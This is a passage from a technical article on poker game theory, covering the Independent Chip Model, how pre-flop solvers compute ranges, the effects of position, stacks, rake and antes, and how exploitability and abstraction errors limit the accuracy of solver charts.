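The big blind now folds hands such as king-eight offsuit, ten-nine suited and a pair of threes. The small blind also risks elimination but shoves slightly more often, because the big blind folds so much more. Under ICM, a shove needs only about 29 percent equity when the big blind calls 27.3 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent under the chip-based formula when the big blind calls 46.6 percent of the time.

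Gilbert (2009) proved in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* that when two players make a bet that is fair in chips, the ICM value of both their stacks falls and that of everyone else's rises, provided that at least one remaining player will win less than the second prize. If two of the three players above staked their whole stacks on a coin toss, the value of each one's stack would fall from $33.33 to an average of $31.67, and the third player's would rise by $3.33.

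We can see why by splitting the prizes into $20 for everyone, another $10 for each of the top two and a further $20 for the winner. The chance of finishing first is proportional to chips, so a fair bet does not change it on average. A player with a third of the chips has a 67 percent chance of finishing in the top two. Betting them all on a coin toss makes that chance either 100 percent or zero, for an average of 50 percent. Gilbert also gives examples in which a fair bet among three or more players is good for some of them.

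The effect is strongest when a third player is nearly out of chips. Ganzfried and Sandholm give an example with the same prizes and stacks of 5,000, 4,900 and 100. The player with 4,900 can expect about $40 by folding, because the shortest stack will almost certainly go out next. Calling an all-in from the leader is worth $50 if the player wins and $20 if the player loses, so the call needs two-thirds equity to break even. The solver maker ICMIZER gives an example from a tournament one elimination away from the prizes. The small blind has 6,000 chips, the big blind has 2,500, and the player who has just folded has only 500. With blinds of 75 and 150, the small blind shoves any two cards at equilibrium, and the big blind calls only with a pair of tens or better, which is 2.3 percent of hands.

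### How well the model fits real tournaments

The largest test so far is by Kim (2025), in *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model*. Kim collected 2,500 chip counts from the ends of tournament days, covering 33,478 players, and compared each player's ICM value with the prize they went on to win. The ICM's mean squared error was 36 percent lower than that of a baseline that assumed players would finish in order of their current stacks.

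Kim then looked for systematic errors in the 1,504 counts with ten or fewer players left. The quarter of players with the most chips won more than the ICM predicted, by 0.56 percent of the remaining prize money on average, and the quarter with the fewest won 0.44 percent less. The ICM showed no clear error for those in between. These errors are modest, since the average player in this group was competing for about 15 percent of the money. They are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the tests treat players as independent even though, as Kim acknowledges, a larger prize for one player leaves less for the others.

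Two smaller studies also found that the ICM undervalues large stacks. They disagreed about small stacks, and Kim's result supports the study that found the ICM overvalues them. The cause could be skill rather than the formula. Discussing the earlier finding, Gilbert noted that better players may have built the larger stacks, and would then keep doing better than their chips suggest.

The ICM uses only stacks and prizes. *The Dependent Chip Model (DCM)* (2021) lists some of what it leaves out, including the position of the blinds, playing styles and how people behave when the next elimination decides who gets paid. The blinds can matter a good deal when stacks are very short. Ganzfried and Sandholm compared ICM values with the results of their computed strategies at every combination of three stacks in their tournament. The average difference was $0.37 for a prize pool of $100. The largest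 was $2.99, when the button had 300 chips, the small blind 12,300 and the big blind 900. The ICM gives the big blind three times the button's chance of winning, but the big blind has to post 600 of those 900 chips. Under the computed strategies, the two short stacks are worth almost the same, $25.86 for the big blind and $25.45 for the button, whereas the ICM gives $28.85 and $22.96.

The formula for the lower places also lacks a model of how chips move between players. Diaconis and Ethier compared it with a simple game in which two randomly chosen players repeatedly toss a coin for one chip. If two players have one chip each and a third has 298, the leader's chance of going out first is about 1 in 45,000 under the ICM and about 1 in 3 million in the coin game. Such errors hardly affect prize values because the events are rare. For the 2019 finalists, using the coin game instead changes the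 shortest stack's share by only about $54,000, or 1 percent. Real no-limit players also bet far more than one chip at a time, and Diaconis and Ethier suspect that data from real tournaments would show all these models to be inadequate.

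## Computing full pre-flop ranges

The all-in-or-fold calculation is simple because a call ends the betting. With 100 big blinds, a player who calls a small raise sees a flop with most of the stack left to bet. The value of that call depends on three more rounds of betting, including how both players would bet all their other hands. Computing each entry in the chart therefore requires a value for the play that follows.

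Solving the whole game would supply those values, but no-limit hold'em is far too large. Johanson measured the size of the heads-up version that computer poker competitions adopted in 2010, with blinds of 50 and 100 chips and stacks of 20,000 (200 big blinds). It has 6.3 × 10^164 positions and 6.4 × 10^161 information sets. That is about 2 × 10^147 times as many information sets as the limit game that took 900 years of processor time. Ordinary CFR would need more than 10^162 bytes of memory for the no-limit game.

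Most of that size comes from the number of possible bets. In 2009 the competition used blinds of 1 and 2 chips and stacks of 400, also 200 big blinds, and Johanson counted 1.4 × 10^51 positions in that game. The newer game is about 10^113 times larger only because each chip is a smaller fraction of the big blind, so a player can bet 99 or 101 chips instead of 100. Johanson expected little practical benefit from distinguishing such bets, and solvers leave most bet sizes out. Even with two or three sizes, the later rounds still take a lot of computation, and solvers differ mainly in how they handle those rounds.

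### Multiplying equity by a realization factor

The method that needs the least computation estimates the share of the pot a hand will collect by multiplying its equity by a realization factor, instead of playing out the later rounds. In the earlier example, the big blind's range had 41 percent equity but won 33 percent of the pot, so its factor is about 0.80. Without a rake, the button gets the rest of the pot. Its range had 59 percent equity and won 67 percent of the pot, so its factor is about 1.14.

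Suppose the button raises to 2.5 big blinds and the small blind folds. The big blind has already posted 1, so a call costs 1.5 and makes a pot of 5.5. To break even, the hand has to collect, on average,

1.5 / 5.5 = 27.3% of the pot

A hand with 38 percent equity against the button's range seems to clear this easily. Whether it does depends on the factor:

| Realization factor | Share of the pot collected | EV of calling | Decision |
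|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.6% | −0.04 bb | Fold |
| 75% | 28.5% | +0.07 bb | Call |

The hand must realize 71.8 percent of its equity to break even. If the house takes 5 percent of the pot, only 5.225 big blinds remain to be won, and the equity needed to break even rises to 28.7 percent. The hand should then fold even if it realizes 75 percent of its equity.

The rest of the calculation is the same as for all-in-or-fold play, where the factor is always 1. The program uses the same table of 169 hand types against each other and averages best responses in the same way, so the method takes very little computation.

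The factors are hard to find. They depend on who acts last, how deep the stacks are and how well the hand plays after the flop. A suited hand with connected ranks usually realizes more of its equity than an offsuit hand with the same equity, because it sometimes makes a straight or flush that wins a large pot. The factors also depend on both players' ranges, which the program has yet to compute. A program that takes its factors from older solutions will keep using them even after its ranges differ from the ones in those solutions. Misjudging one borderline hand by five percentage points costs about a tenth of a big blind at most, but a factor that is wrong for a whole class of hands can make the program wrongly play or fold every borderline hand in that class.

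### Building full trees on a sample of flops

A solver can calculate these values instead of guessing them. It attaches flop, turn and river trees to the pre-flop tree and runs CFR on the combined tree. The pre-flop strategies determine which hands reach each flop, and the results on those flops update the pre-flop regrets.

There are 52 × 51 × 50 / 6 = 22,100 possible flops. Merging flops that differ only in the names of the suits leaves 1,755 types:

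| Ranks on the flop | Rank combinations | Suit patterns for each | Types | Deals for each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 13 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| One pair | 156 | 2 | 312 | 12 |
| All different | 286 | 5 | 1,430 | 4, 12 or 24 |

Solving every type of flop takes a great deal of memory. PioSOLVER's *UPI (Universal Poker Interface) documentation* (2015) describes a program that keeps its whole tree in memory and reports a separate strategy for each of the 1,326 hands. Its built-in speed test uses a tree of about 2.7 gigabytes. With a tree of that size for each type of flop, the program would need about 4.7 terabytes for just one sequence of pre-flop actions. Each sequence needs its own set of trees because the pot and ranges after a raise and a call differ from those after a re-raise and a call.

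According to the documentation, leaving out the "donk bet", in which the player who called before the flop bets first into the raiser, cuts the size of a flop tree almost in half. PioSOLVER has a separate command for building pre-flop trees, with settings that include whether the betting ends when the small blind just calls the big blind.

To fit the trees into memory, the solver can use a few dozen flops, each weighted for the flops it represents. Fifty trees of 2.7 gigabytes would take 135 gigabytes. But using so few flops introduces sampling error. About 21.7 percent of all flops contain a six, so a random sample of 25 should have five or six such flops. The standard deviation is about two, so a sample with only three would not be unusual. The solver would then find an equilibrium for a game in which sixes come on the flop too rarely. It would undervalue a pair of sixes, which relies heavily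 on making three of a kind, and the opponent's ranges would adjust to the same distorted deck.

Choosing the flops deliberately works better than drawing them at random. The designer can pick and weight flops so that the frequencies of ranks and suit patterns, and the average equity of each starting hand, are close to their true values. This controls errors only in the features the designer checked. A hand's EV after betting may still be wrong, because two flops with similar equities can play differently.

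### Solving one smaller game with grouped hands

Another approach keeps every flop but puts hands into groups. The solver builds an abstraction, a smaller game in which players have only a few bet sizes and must play every hand in a group the same way, and solves it with Monte Carlo CFR. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives the size of such games as around 10^14 situations, compared with more than 10^160 in the full heads-up game.

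Average equity alone is a poor basis for grouping hands before the river. A middling pair may have about 50 percent equity on the flop and stay roughly there whatever cards come. A strong draw may also have 50 percent, but by the river it has either made its hand or missed. Programs therefore compare how each hand's strength is distributed over the cards still to come. A common measure, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the pair always stays at 50 percent and the draw ends at either 0 or 100, all the probability must move 50 points, so the distance is 50 even though the averages match. A clustering algorithm then groups hands with small distances between them.

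Before the flop there are only 169 types of hand, so the solver does not need to group them, and the chart can have a separate entry for each. The chart can still contain errors caused by grouping hands later in the game. For example, if the solver puts two different flushes in one group on the river, it will misestimate the value of the suited hands that make them.

Slumbot, which GTO Wizard AI beat, computed its whole strategy in advance from an abstraction, according to Provost and colleagues. Commercial products also use this method. *Why Poker AI Is Hard* reports that PokerSkill, a software vendor, compresses both the deck and the betting, yet its six-player strategy still has 2.8 billion rows.

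Other programs compute a more detailed strategy near the end of the hand. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) describes how Claudico worked out both players' ranges from its precomputed strategy when it reached the endgame. It calculated each hand's equity against those ranges, formed new groups of hands for that situation, and solved the resulting game exactly by linear programming during play. This improves late decisions, but the pre-flop frequencies still come from the rough precomputed strategy.

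An experiment by Moravčík and colleagues separates the effect of restricting bets from that of grouping hands. They solved heads-up hold'em with 100-big-blind stacks and no grouping, but let players only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. The strategy took almost 2 terabytes of memory and about 14 years of processor time. They tested it against a simple opponent that knew the strategy and chose whichever action looked best if nobody bet again. This opponent lost 536 mbb per hand when limited to the same bets, but won 2,403 mbb per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes on the turn and river. That is more than three times what it would win from a player who always folds.

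The strategy lost so much because it had to treat each unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes it knew. This is a severe problem for a program that plays whole hands by itself, but it is less damaging for a person using a pre-flop chart, who does not have to follow the same solution's mistaken river calls. Still, a person who faces a raise to 4 big blinds and uses a chart made for a raise to 2.5 is also treating one bet size as another.

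Memory is now cheap enough that games of this size can be solved without grouping hands. *Principles of GTO*, a page from a vendor of precomputed solutions, describes machines with around 512 processor cores and 2 terabytes of memory each. One such machine could do 14 years of processor work in about ten days if its cores were as fast as the ones Moravčík and colleagues used.

### Learning the values with a neural network

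A chess program can stop looking ahead after several moves and estimate how good the position is. This does not work directly in poker, because the value of a set of shared cards and a pot depends on the players' ranges. On a king-high flop, a pair of jacks is worth much more against a range with few kings. The ranges change with each iteration of CFR, so a value that was right for the first iteration will be wrong for the hundredth.

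DeepStack, a program by Moravčík and colleagues, solves this by including each player's range in the input to its neural networks, as a probability for every hand or group of hands. The networks also take the shared cards and the pot as a fraction of the stacks, and they estimate the value of each possible hand for each player. The solver runs a network again on every iteration, with the current ranges.

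When it has to act before or on the flop, DeepStack proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a small tree that covers the rest of the current betting round.
2. It runs CFR on that tree, using a network for the value of each position in which the dealer would turn up the next card.
3. It chooses an action at random with the resulting probabilities, and then discards the strategy.
4. It keeps only its own range and a list of what the opponent could expect to earn with each hand.

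At its next decision, DeepStack builds a new tree from those two lists. The second list has the same role as the selling prices in Brown and Sandholm's coin game. While solving the tree, it gives an imagined opponent the option of taking the listed value for their hand instead of playing on. The new strategy therefore has to keep the opponent from earning more than the listed value with any hand. The update does not depend on which bet the opponent made, so DeepStack never has to translate an odd-sized bet into a familiar one.

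Stopping the search at a fixed depth reduces the game from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17, and allowing only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about 10^7. An ordinary graphics card can solve a game of that size in under five seconds.

Training the networks took much longer. The team worked backwards from the end of the hand:

| Network | Training examples | How the team computed the values | Cost |
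|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 million | Solved each situation to the end of the hand | More than 175 years of processor time |
| Flop | 1 million | Solved the flop betting, with the turn network for what follows | Half a year on one graphics processor |
| End of pre-flop betting | 10 million | Averaged the flop network's values over all 22,100 flops | Not given |

These examples used random ranges because CFR passes through many poor strategies before approaching an equilibrium, and a network trained only on sensible ranges would give inaccurate values for the ranges those strategies produce. In the turn situations, players could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, so the networks learned the values of a game limited to those bet sizes.

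For pre-flop decisions, DeepStack runs 1,000 iterations. The first 980 use the quick pre-flop network and do not count towards the average strategy. The last 20 evaluate all 22,100 flops with the flop network. DeepStack also stores every pre-flop solution for reuse, so it builds a chart as it plays. Its median pre-flop decision took 0.04 seconds.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's values are always within ε of the truth, the exploitability after T iterations is less than

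k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. More computing time shrinks the second term but not the first. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) warns that wrong predictions could make the resulting strategy highly exploitable. The theorem also assumes that the tree contains every legal bet, which DeepStack's does not.

On situations it had not seen in training, the flop network had an average error of 0.034 of the pot by the team's measure. In the 5.5-big-blind pot from the borderline call, that would be 0.19 big blinds, nearly twice the 0.10 difference between realizing 70 and 75 percent of the equity. Errors partly cancel out when averaged over the 22,100 flops, and some of the measured error may not be real, since a situation can have several equilibria with different values for individual hands. The pre-flop network's error in reproducing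 the flop network's averages was much smaller, at 0.000055, but any bias in those averages carries over to it.

The main advantage of this method is that one training run can be reused for many later solutions. It is less clear whether DeepStack's training was worth the computation. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* puts it at over a million core hours and says that DeepStack never defeated the best earlier programs. The paper presents another way to stop the search early, and a program using it did beat them with orders of magnitude less computation.

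GTO Wizard AI is the same kind of system. Provost and colleagues describe it as combining equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning to compute strategies in real time. It learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play, whereas DeepStack's networks learned from random situations. The company designed it for games with different numbers of players, stack depths, bet sizes, rakes and antes, not only for heads-up play.

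Quintace's *Cash Format Transitions* describes another trained model, which takes table size, stack depth, ante, number of blinds and rake as inputs. The vendor can change one input and get a new strategy from the same model. This is convenient for studying what changes a range, although the strategies may contain errors that solving each game separately would avoid.

### What the user specifies

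A solver finds an equilibrium of whatever game its user describes. For a custom pre-flop solution, the description usually includes:

- the number of players and each player's stack
- the blinds and antes, and any straddle (an extra blind that a player posts before the deal)
- the rake and its cap, or the prizes and bounties of a tournament
- the raise sizes available at each decision, and whether players may limp
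- how accurate the solution has to be before the solver stops

A mistake in one of these can be easy to miss. *Heads-up Solutions with Big Blind Ante*, by a GTO Wizard user, gives an example from the site's tournament charts, which had each player post an ante of 12.5 percent of a big blind. With eight players, that adds up to one big blind, the same as in tournaments where the big blind posts a single ante for the whole table. With two players, it adds up to only a quarter of a big blind, while the real ante is still a whole one. To call a heads-up raise to 2.5 big blinds, the big blind needs 28.6 percent equity with the chart's ante but only 25 percent with the real one, so the chart folds too many hands.

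Bet sizes require the most judgement, because each new size makes the tree larger. Moravčík and colleagues measured what is lost by leaving sizes out. They solved 100 random river situations with different sets of bets and compared the values with those from a long run that used eight sizes, from the minimum bet to ten times the pot. Players could also fold, call or go all-in in every version.

| Bet sizes available | Tree size | Absolute error in the values (mbb per hand) |
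|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 100,000 | 58.2 |
| The pot | 61,000 | 25.5 |
| Twice the pot | 48,000 | 64.8 |
| Half the pot, the pot | 126,000 | 41.4 |
| The pot, twice the pot | 204,000 | 27.7 |
| Half the pot, the pot, twice the pot | 360,000 | 21.0 |
| All eight sizes | 555,000 | 18.1 |

Even the full set had an error of 18.1, because this run had 1,000 iterations and the reference had 4,000. A single pot-sized bet came surprisingly close to that error with a tree about a ninth as large. Adding a half-pot bet made the values less accurate, so more bet sizes do not always give a better answer.

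Some tools also restrict the form of the strategy. ICMIZER's *Calculating Equilibrium Ranges for Raise Situations* explains that the tool's beta version could only include a hand in a range or leave it out. The company considered the results very close to a full solution in most situations, but planned to add mixed strategies.

### How position and stack depth change the ranges

Position has the clearest effect. In Quintace's figures for six players with 100 big blinds and no ante, the first player to act enters the pot with 17.2 percent of hands, the next with 22.9 percent, the cutoff (the seat before the button) with 28.1 percent and the button with 43.3 percent. The first player has five opponents still to act, while the button has only the two blinds and will act last on every later round. If each opponent still to act has a 5 percent chance of holding a very strong hand, the chance that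 none does is about 77 percent for the first player and 90 percent for the button. At a nine-player table, the first player faces eight opponents and the chance falls to 66 percent. In Quintace's model, that player enters with only 11 percent of hands.

Stack depth mostly affects the late positions and the big blind. These figures are again for six players without an ante:

| Stack | First player enters | Button enters | Big blind folds to a cutoff raise | Calls | Re-raises |
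|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bb | 15.6% | 30.6% | 67.4% | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| 50 bb | 17.8% | 39.4% | 50.4% | 34.7% | 14.9% |
| 100 bb | 17.2% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 39.2% | 12.6% |
| 200 bb | 17.5% | 46.9% | 47.8% | 37.3% | 14.9% |
| 600 bb | 17.6% | 49.2% | 47.9% | 43.4% | 8.6% |

The cutoff raises to 2.5 big blinds in every row, so the big blind always needs the same amount to call. With 20 big blinds, however, calling uses up a good part of the stack and leaves little to win later, so the big blind goes all-in with most of the hands it doesn't fold. An interview in Card Player about solver-made charts recommends that the first player to raise open fewer hands at 20 big blinds than at 50, because opponents will go all-in more often. Deep stacks favour hands such as small pairs and suited connectors, which occasionally make a very strong hand and can then win a lot. The button benefits most from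 this because it acts last, while the range of the first player to act hardly changes.

These percentages are less exact than they look, and Quintace itself advises citing the patterns rather than the numbers. When the first three players at a nine-player table fold, the other six face almost the same game as at a six-player table. But the model's button enters with 49.8 percent of hands at the nine-player table, with an average raise of 2.2 big blinds, and with 43.3 percent at the six-player table, with an average raise of 4.8. The likely reason is that the two raise sizes earn nearly the same and the model settled on a different one at each table, with ranges to match. Quintace says instead that the extra folds make the blinds' hands weaker, but that effect should be small and in the opposite direction, because players mostly fold low cards, which leaves slightly more high cards for the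 blinds.

### How rake and antes change the ranges

Most card rooms take no rake from a hand that ends before the flop. A higher rake therefore affects callers much more than raisers. When Quintace raised the rake from 3 to 5 percent and its cap from 3 to 5 big blinds, the button still entered with 43.3 percent of hands, and the cutoff changed only from 28.1 to 29.4. The big blind's response to the cutoff changed much more:

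| Rake | Folds | Calls | Re-raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48.2% | 39.2% | 12.6% |
| 5% | 56.1% | 29.0% | 15.0% |

Some hands move from calling to re-raising because a successful re-raise wins the pot before the house takes any rake. Quintace also lists figures for a game without rake, but the model used its default setting for them, so they are identical to the 3 percent figures and don't describe rake-free play.

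In *Poker Strategy*, Little compares two cases that are more extreme. In both, the cutoff raises to 2.75 big blinds with 100-big-blind stacks. The big blind should continue with 28 percent of hands in a cash game with a rake and no ante, and with 76 percent, including every suited hand, in a tournament with a one-big-blind ante and no rake. In the cash game, the big blind should fold offsuit hands as strong as ace-eight and king-nine.

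The price of a call explains this only if many hands are close to the borderline. Before any rake, the big blind needs to win an average of 29.2 percent of the pot to justify calling in the cash game and 25 percent in the tournament. That difference of about four points, plus the rake, changes the decision for nearly half of all hands, so realization factors need to be accurate.

Raise size also helps explain why the two sources disagree. With a 5 percent rake, Quintace's big blind continues with about 44 percent of hands, compared with 28 percent in Little's chart. If Little's rake is also 5 percent, his larger raise increases the share of the pot the big blind needs from 28.7 to 30.7 percent, and a difference of two percentage points can affect many hands. A player who compares their charts might think they contradict each other, but they mainly describe different games.

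Little advises the small blind never to call a raise in a raked game without an ante. Calling lets the big blind call cheaply too, and the small blind must then act first on every later round for a pot that the house will rake. A re-raise may win the pot at once, and if someone calls, a capped rake matters less because the pot is larger.

Antes have the opposite effect because they add to the pot without adding to the price of a call. In Quintace's six-player game, the big blind continues with 51.8 percent of hands without an ante and 76.5 percent when each player antes a quarter of a big blind. When each player antes one big blind, the button enters with 79 percent of hands and often limps, which it never does without an ante.

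A straddle also adds chips, but the player who posts it acts last before the flop and may re-raise. With a straddle of two big blinds, the first three seats enter slightly more often, while the button's entry rate drops from 43.3 to 28.9 percent because it faces three blinds instead of two.

### From chart libraries to custom solutions

*How Poker Solvers Evolved* (Brzozowski, 2025) reports that a developer known as Ol Ostrov privately built the first modern poker solver in 2013 and sold it to a few high-stakes professionals for around $200,000. By 2015, players could run PioSOLVER on a home computer. The program's speed test takes about 30 seconds on a four-core processor.

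Pre-flop solutions remained slow to compute, so vendors calculated them in advance and sold access to the charts. Poker Academy's *Preflop Charts* advertises a library of more than 1.5 million charts for stacks from 3 to 100 big blinds, which the company spent years computing with the program Monker. About a million are for tables with unequal stacks, but these still cover only a small part of what can happen in a tournament. If nine players could each have one of just ten stack sizes, there would be a billion combinations before considering prizes or bounties.

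By late 2026 players could solve their own situation instead of searching for a similar one. Pitt (2026), in *More Powerful Than Ever*, describes a GTO Wizard feature, released that September, that solves pre-flop situations for up to nine players with stacks of up to 250 big blinds, either for chips or for prize money under the ICM. Users set the stacks, antes, payouts, bounties and raise sizes, and can import them from a hand they played online. Most situations take about one second, whereas changing a single stack could previously mean waiting another half hour. The feature runs on the company's machines, so it works on a phone. The regular price was $359 a month, or $289 a month with an annual subscription.

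The most important restriction is that at most three players can reach the flop, and in practice it also limits who can call. Users complain in *Ultra multiway tool needs to allow for overcalls*, a thread on GTO Wizard's feedback board about its custom pre-flop solver, that after a raise and one call, only the big blind can also call, and everyone in between has to re-raise or fold.

This leaves out common plays, some of which may be correct. One user argues that in a tournament with antes and no rake, players in every later seat should call with some hands after a raise and a call. If so, removing those calls also changes the other ranges. The first caller no longer risks playing against several opponents, which makes calling more attractive than it should be, and the raiser faces fewer opponents on the flop. GTO Wizard plans to add these calls, but each extra caller makes the tree much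 larger and adds another range to every later round.

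## How accurate a computed chart is

A frequency in a solver's chart can be wrong because the solver stopped before it reached an equilibrium, or because it solved a different game from the one people play. For example, a pre-flop solution computed without the option to call behind another caller may be almost exact for that simplified game and still be wrong about hands that should make that call. Solver makers publish a figure for the error from stopping early, but they have no comparable figure for the error from solving a different game.

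### What the Nash distance measures

The published figure, which players call the Nash distance, is the exploitability of the solver's strategies against opponents limited to the solver's bet sizes and card groups.

PioSOLVER lets the user choose the accuracy at which it stops, in chips or as a fraction of the pot. According to a reply in *Why is exploitability in percent and what is it in regard to?*, WASM Postflop and Desktop Postflop show exploitability as a percentage of the starting pot. PokerSkill's glossary page *Nash Equilibrium* mentions big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) as another common unit.

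Among vendors, Poker Scientist advertises Nash distances from 0.01 to 0.15 percent of the pot, and Poker Academy's *GTO Postflop Solver* an average of 0.6 percent. The same percentage means different amounts in different pots:

| Nash distance | Pre-flop solution, 1.5 bb in the blinds | Flop solution, 5.5 bb in the pot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.15 mbb | 0.55 mbb |
| 0.15% | 2.25 mbb | 8.25 mbb |
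| 0.6% | 9 mbb | 33 mbb |

The flop figures apply only to hands that reach that flop. By the pre-flop measure, Cepheus has a Nash distance of about 0.07 percent. Adding the two players' possible gains gives twice the figure that averaging them does, so two vendors' numbers are comparable only if both use the same method.

A solution's total exploitability can be low even when one branch is badly solved. PLO Trainer's *What is Convergence?* gives an example from Omaha, a form of poker where each player gets four private cards. The first player opens 12.2 percent of hands and the next calls with 6.3 percent, so both happen in about 0.8 percent of deals. An error there that costs a big blind adds less than 8 mbb to the total. Real players call more often than that, so they reach this branch, look up the solution and find strange advice. PioSOLVER can calculate the exploitability of a single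 branch and solve that branch further, which is sensible to do before trusting a rare line.

Some mixed frequencies stay mixed however long the solver runs. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player has to bluff with a third of jacks. PLO Trainer's claim that mixed frequencies would eventually converge to 0 or 100 percent is therefore not true in general.

More iterations cannot fix errors caused by restricting the game. Moravčík and colleagues' 100-big-blind strategy, limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, lost 2,403 mbb per hand to a simple opponent with 56 bet sizes. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that a full best response limited to the strategy's own bet sizes would win only 90 mbb per hand, which is the figure a Nash distance would have given.

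### When a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

Solving a larger game that is closer to the real one can produce a more exploitable strategy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues showed this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009) using Leduc hold'em, which has two jacks, two queens and two kings, with one private card for each player and one shared card. The game is small enough that exploitability can be measured exactly. They solved simplified versions of it and tested the resulting strategies in the full game.

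| Form of the game | What both players could distinguish or do | Exploitability (thousandths of a small bet per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No private cards told apart | 756 |
| Limit | Kings told apart from other cards | 272 |
| Limit | Jacks, queens and kings told apart | 360 |
| No-limit | Bet all-in only | 238 |
| No-limit | Bet the pot or all-in | 373 |
| No-limit | Bet half the pot, the pot, twice the pot or all-in | 94 |

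In the limit versions, players also knew whether the shared card paired their own, but nothing else about it. Letting both players tell jacks from queens made the strategy worse by about a third, and adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in game made it worse by more than half.

A small game without cards shows how this happens. The first player chooses A or B, the second chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives the first player's winnings.

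| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the first player should choose B eight times in nine, which guarantees 5.33. If a solver leaves out c and d, any strategy that chooses B at least five times in eight is an equilibrium strategy, and guarantees between 3.75 and 5.33 in the full game. If the solver then puts back c but not d, A becomes more attractive because it earns 8 against c, while d, the action that punishes A, is still missing. The only equilibrium now has the first player choosing B six times in eleven. That strategy guarantees 6.36 when the opponent can't choose d, but only 3.27 in the full game, which is less than any equilibrium strategy from the game without c and d guarantees there.

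In poker, a solver likewise learns to exploit weaknesses that only its simplified opponent has. Waugh and colleagues trained a player with full information about the cards against an opponent with a restricted view of the shared card, and the resulting strategy was exploitable for 491. When they instead trained a player that could not tell private cards apart against an opponent with full information, the strategy was exploitable for only 219, so simplifying the opponent did more harm than simplifying the player.

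Luck also matters, because equilibria of the same simplified game can differ widely in quality. In one of the limit versions, the solver happened to find a strategy exploitable for 346, while another equilibrium of the same game was exploitable for 233. Even when the best equilibrium of each game is chosen, a finer game can produce a more exploitable strategy. The best equilibrium with all three ranks distinguished was exploitable for 358, compared with 272 for the coarser game.

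Larger abstractions are still usually a good choice. Later work on full limit hold'em did not find these reversals to be common with the usual ways of grouping hands, but there is no general guarantee. In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, Kroer and Sandholm proved the first limits on how badly an approximate equilibrium of a simplified game can do in the original. The best practical methods of grouping hands do not meet the conditions that earlier guarantees required. The paper also breaks down the error exactly without those conditions, but the breakdown depends on the particular strategy, so it cannot guarantee an abstraction's quality in advance.

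### The best strategy an abstraction can hold

Waugh and colleagues also proved that the reversals disappear if the opponent plays the full game, so refining the player's own view can then only help. Storing such an opponent's strategy and regrets for limit hold'em would have taken 140 terabytes.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) describes CFR-BR, a method that avoids most of that storage. It trains a player that groups similar hands against an opponent that treats every hand separately. It stores the opponent's strategy only for the pre-flop and flop betting, which takes about one gigabyte. On each iteration, it deals a random flop and turn, computes the opponent's best response from there to the end of the hand, updates the player's strategy and discards the best response. The player's strategy converges to the least exploitable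 one that the abstraction allows.

| Abstraction of limit hold'em | Information sets | Ordinary CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups, with earlier groups remembered | 57 million | 305 mbb | 93 mbb |
| 9,000 groups, with earlier groups forgotten | 57 million | 289 mbb | 61 mbb |
| The one used by Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 mbb | 41 mbb |

So most of the error in the ordinary strategies came from training against the wrong opponent, and the groups allowed much better play. The 9,000-group strategy also beat the ordinary strategy computed from an abstraction a hundred times larger.

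In the runs with ordinary CFR, a smaller Nash distance did not always mean a less exploitable strategy. In the 10-group game, exploitability in real limit hold'em fell to 277 mbb after about 45 minutes, then rose to 305 as the program kept running, even though the strategy was still getting closer to equilibrium in the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues call this overfitting.

However, CFR-BR's safer strategies lost 17 to 26 mbb per hand to ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstraction, and they also did worse than those strategies against Hyperborean 2011. A strategy designed for the worst-case opponent gives up some profit against opponents with the same limitations.

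### Testing programs in no-limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues could measure all this because exact best responses are feasible in limit hold'em. In no-limit they were not, so Lisý and Bowling devised a cheaper test, the local best response. The tester has access to the program's strategy and plays ordinary hands against it:

1. It starts with every hand the program could hold, all equally likely.
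2. After each action by the program, it looks up how often the program takes that action with each hand, and updates the range.
3. For each of its own possible actions, it calculates the chance that the program folds and, if not, the chance of winning at showdown.
4. It takes the action with the highest EV, on the assumption that nobody bets again.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the tester has a 30 percent chance of winning if it checks. If it bets 100, the program folds 60 percent of its range, and the tester wins 20 percent of the time against the rest. Checking is worth 30 chips, while betting is worth

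0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44 chips

so the tester bets. It has played a legal strategy throughout, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response. They are therefore a minimum for the program's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested two older competition programs from the University of Alberta and the programs that finished second and third in 2016. All winnings are in mbb per hand:

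| Program | Tester may only call or fold | Tester may also bet the pot or all-in from the turn | Tester has 56 bet sizes from the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750. Each of the four programs lost at least four times that much against its worst opponent.

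Little of this loss came from unfamiliar bet sizes. When the tester used only bet sizes already in Hyperborean 2014's strategy, it won 4,789 mbb per hand, about as much as with all 56 sizes. The program had no bets to translate, so its losses had to come from the way it grouped hands.

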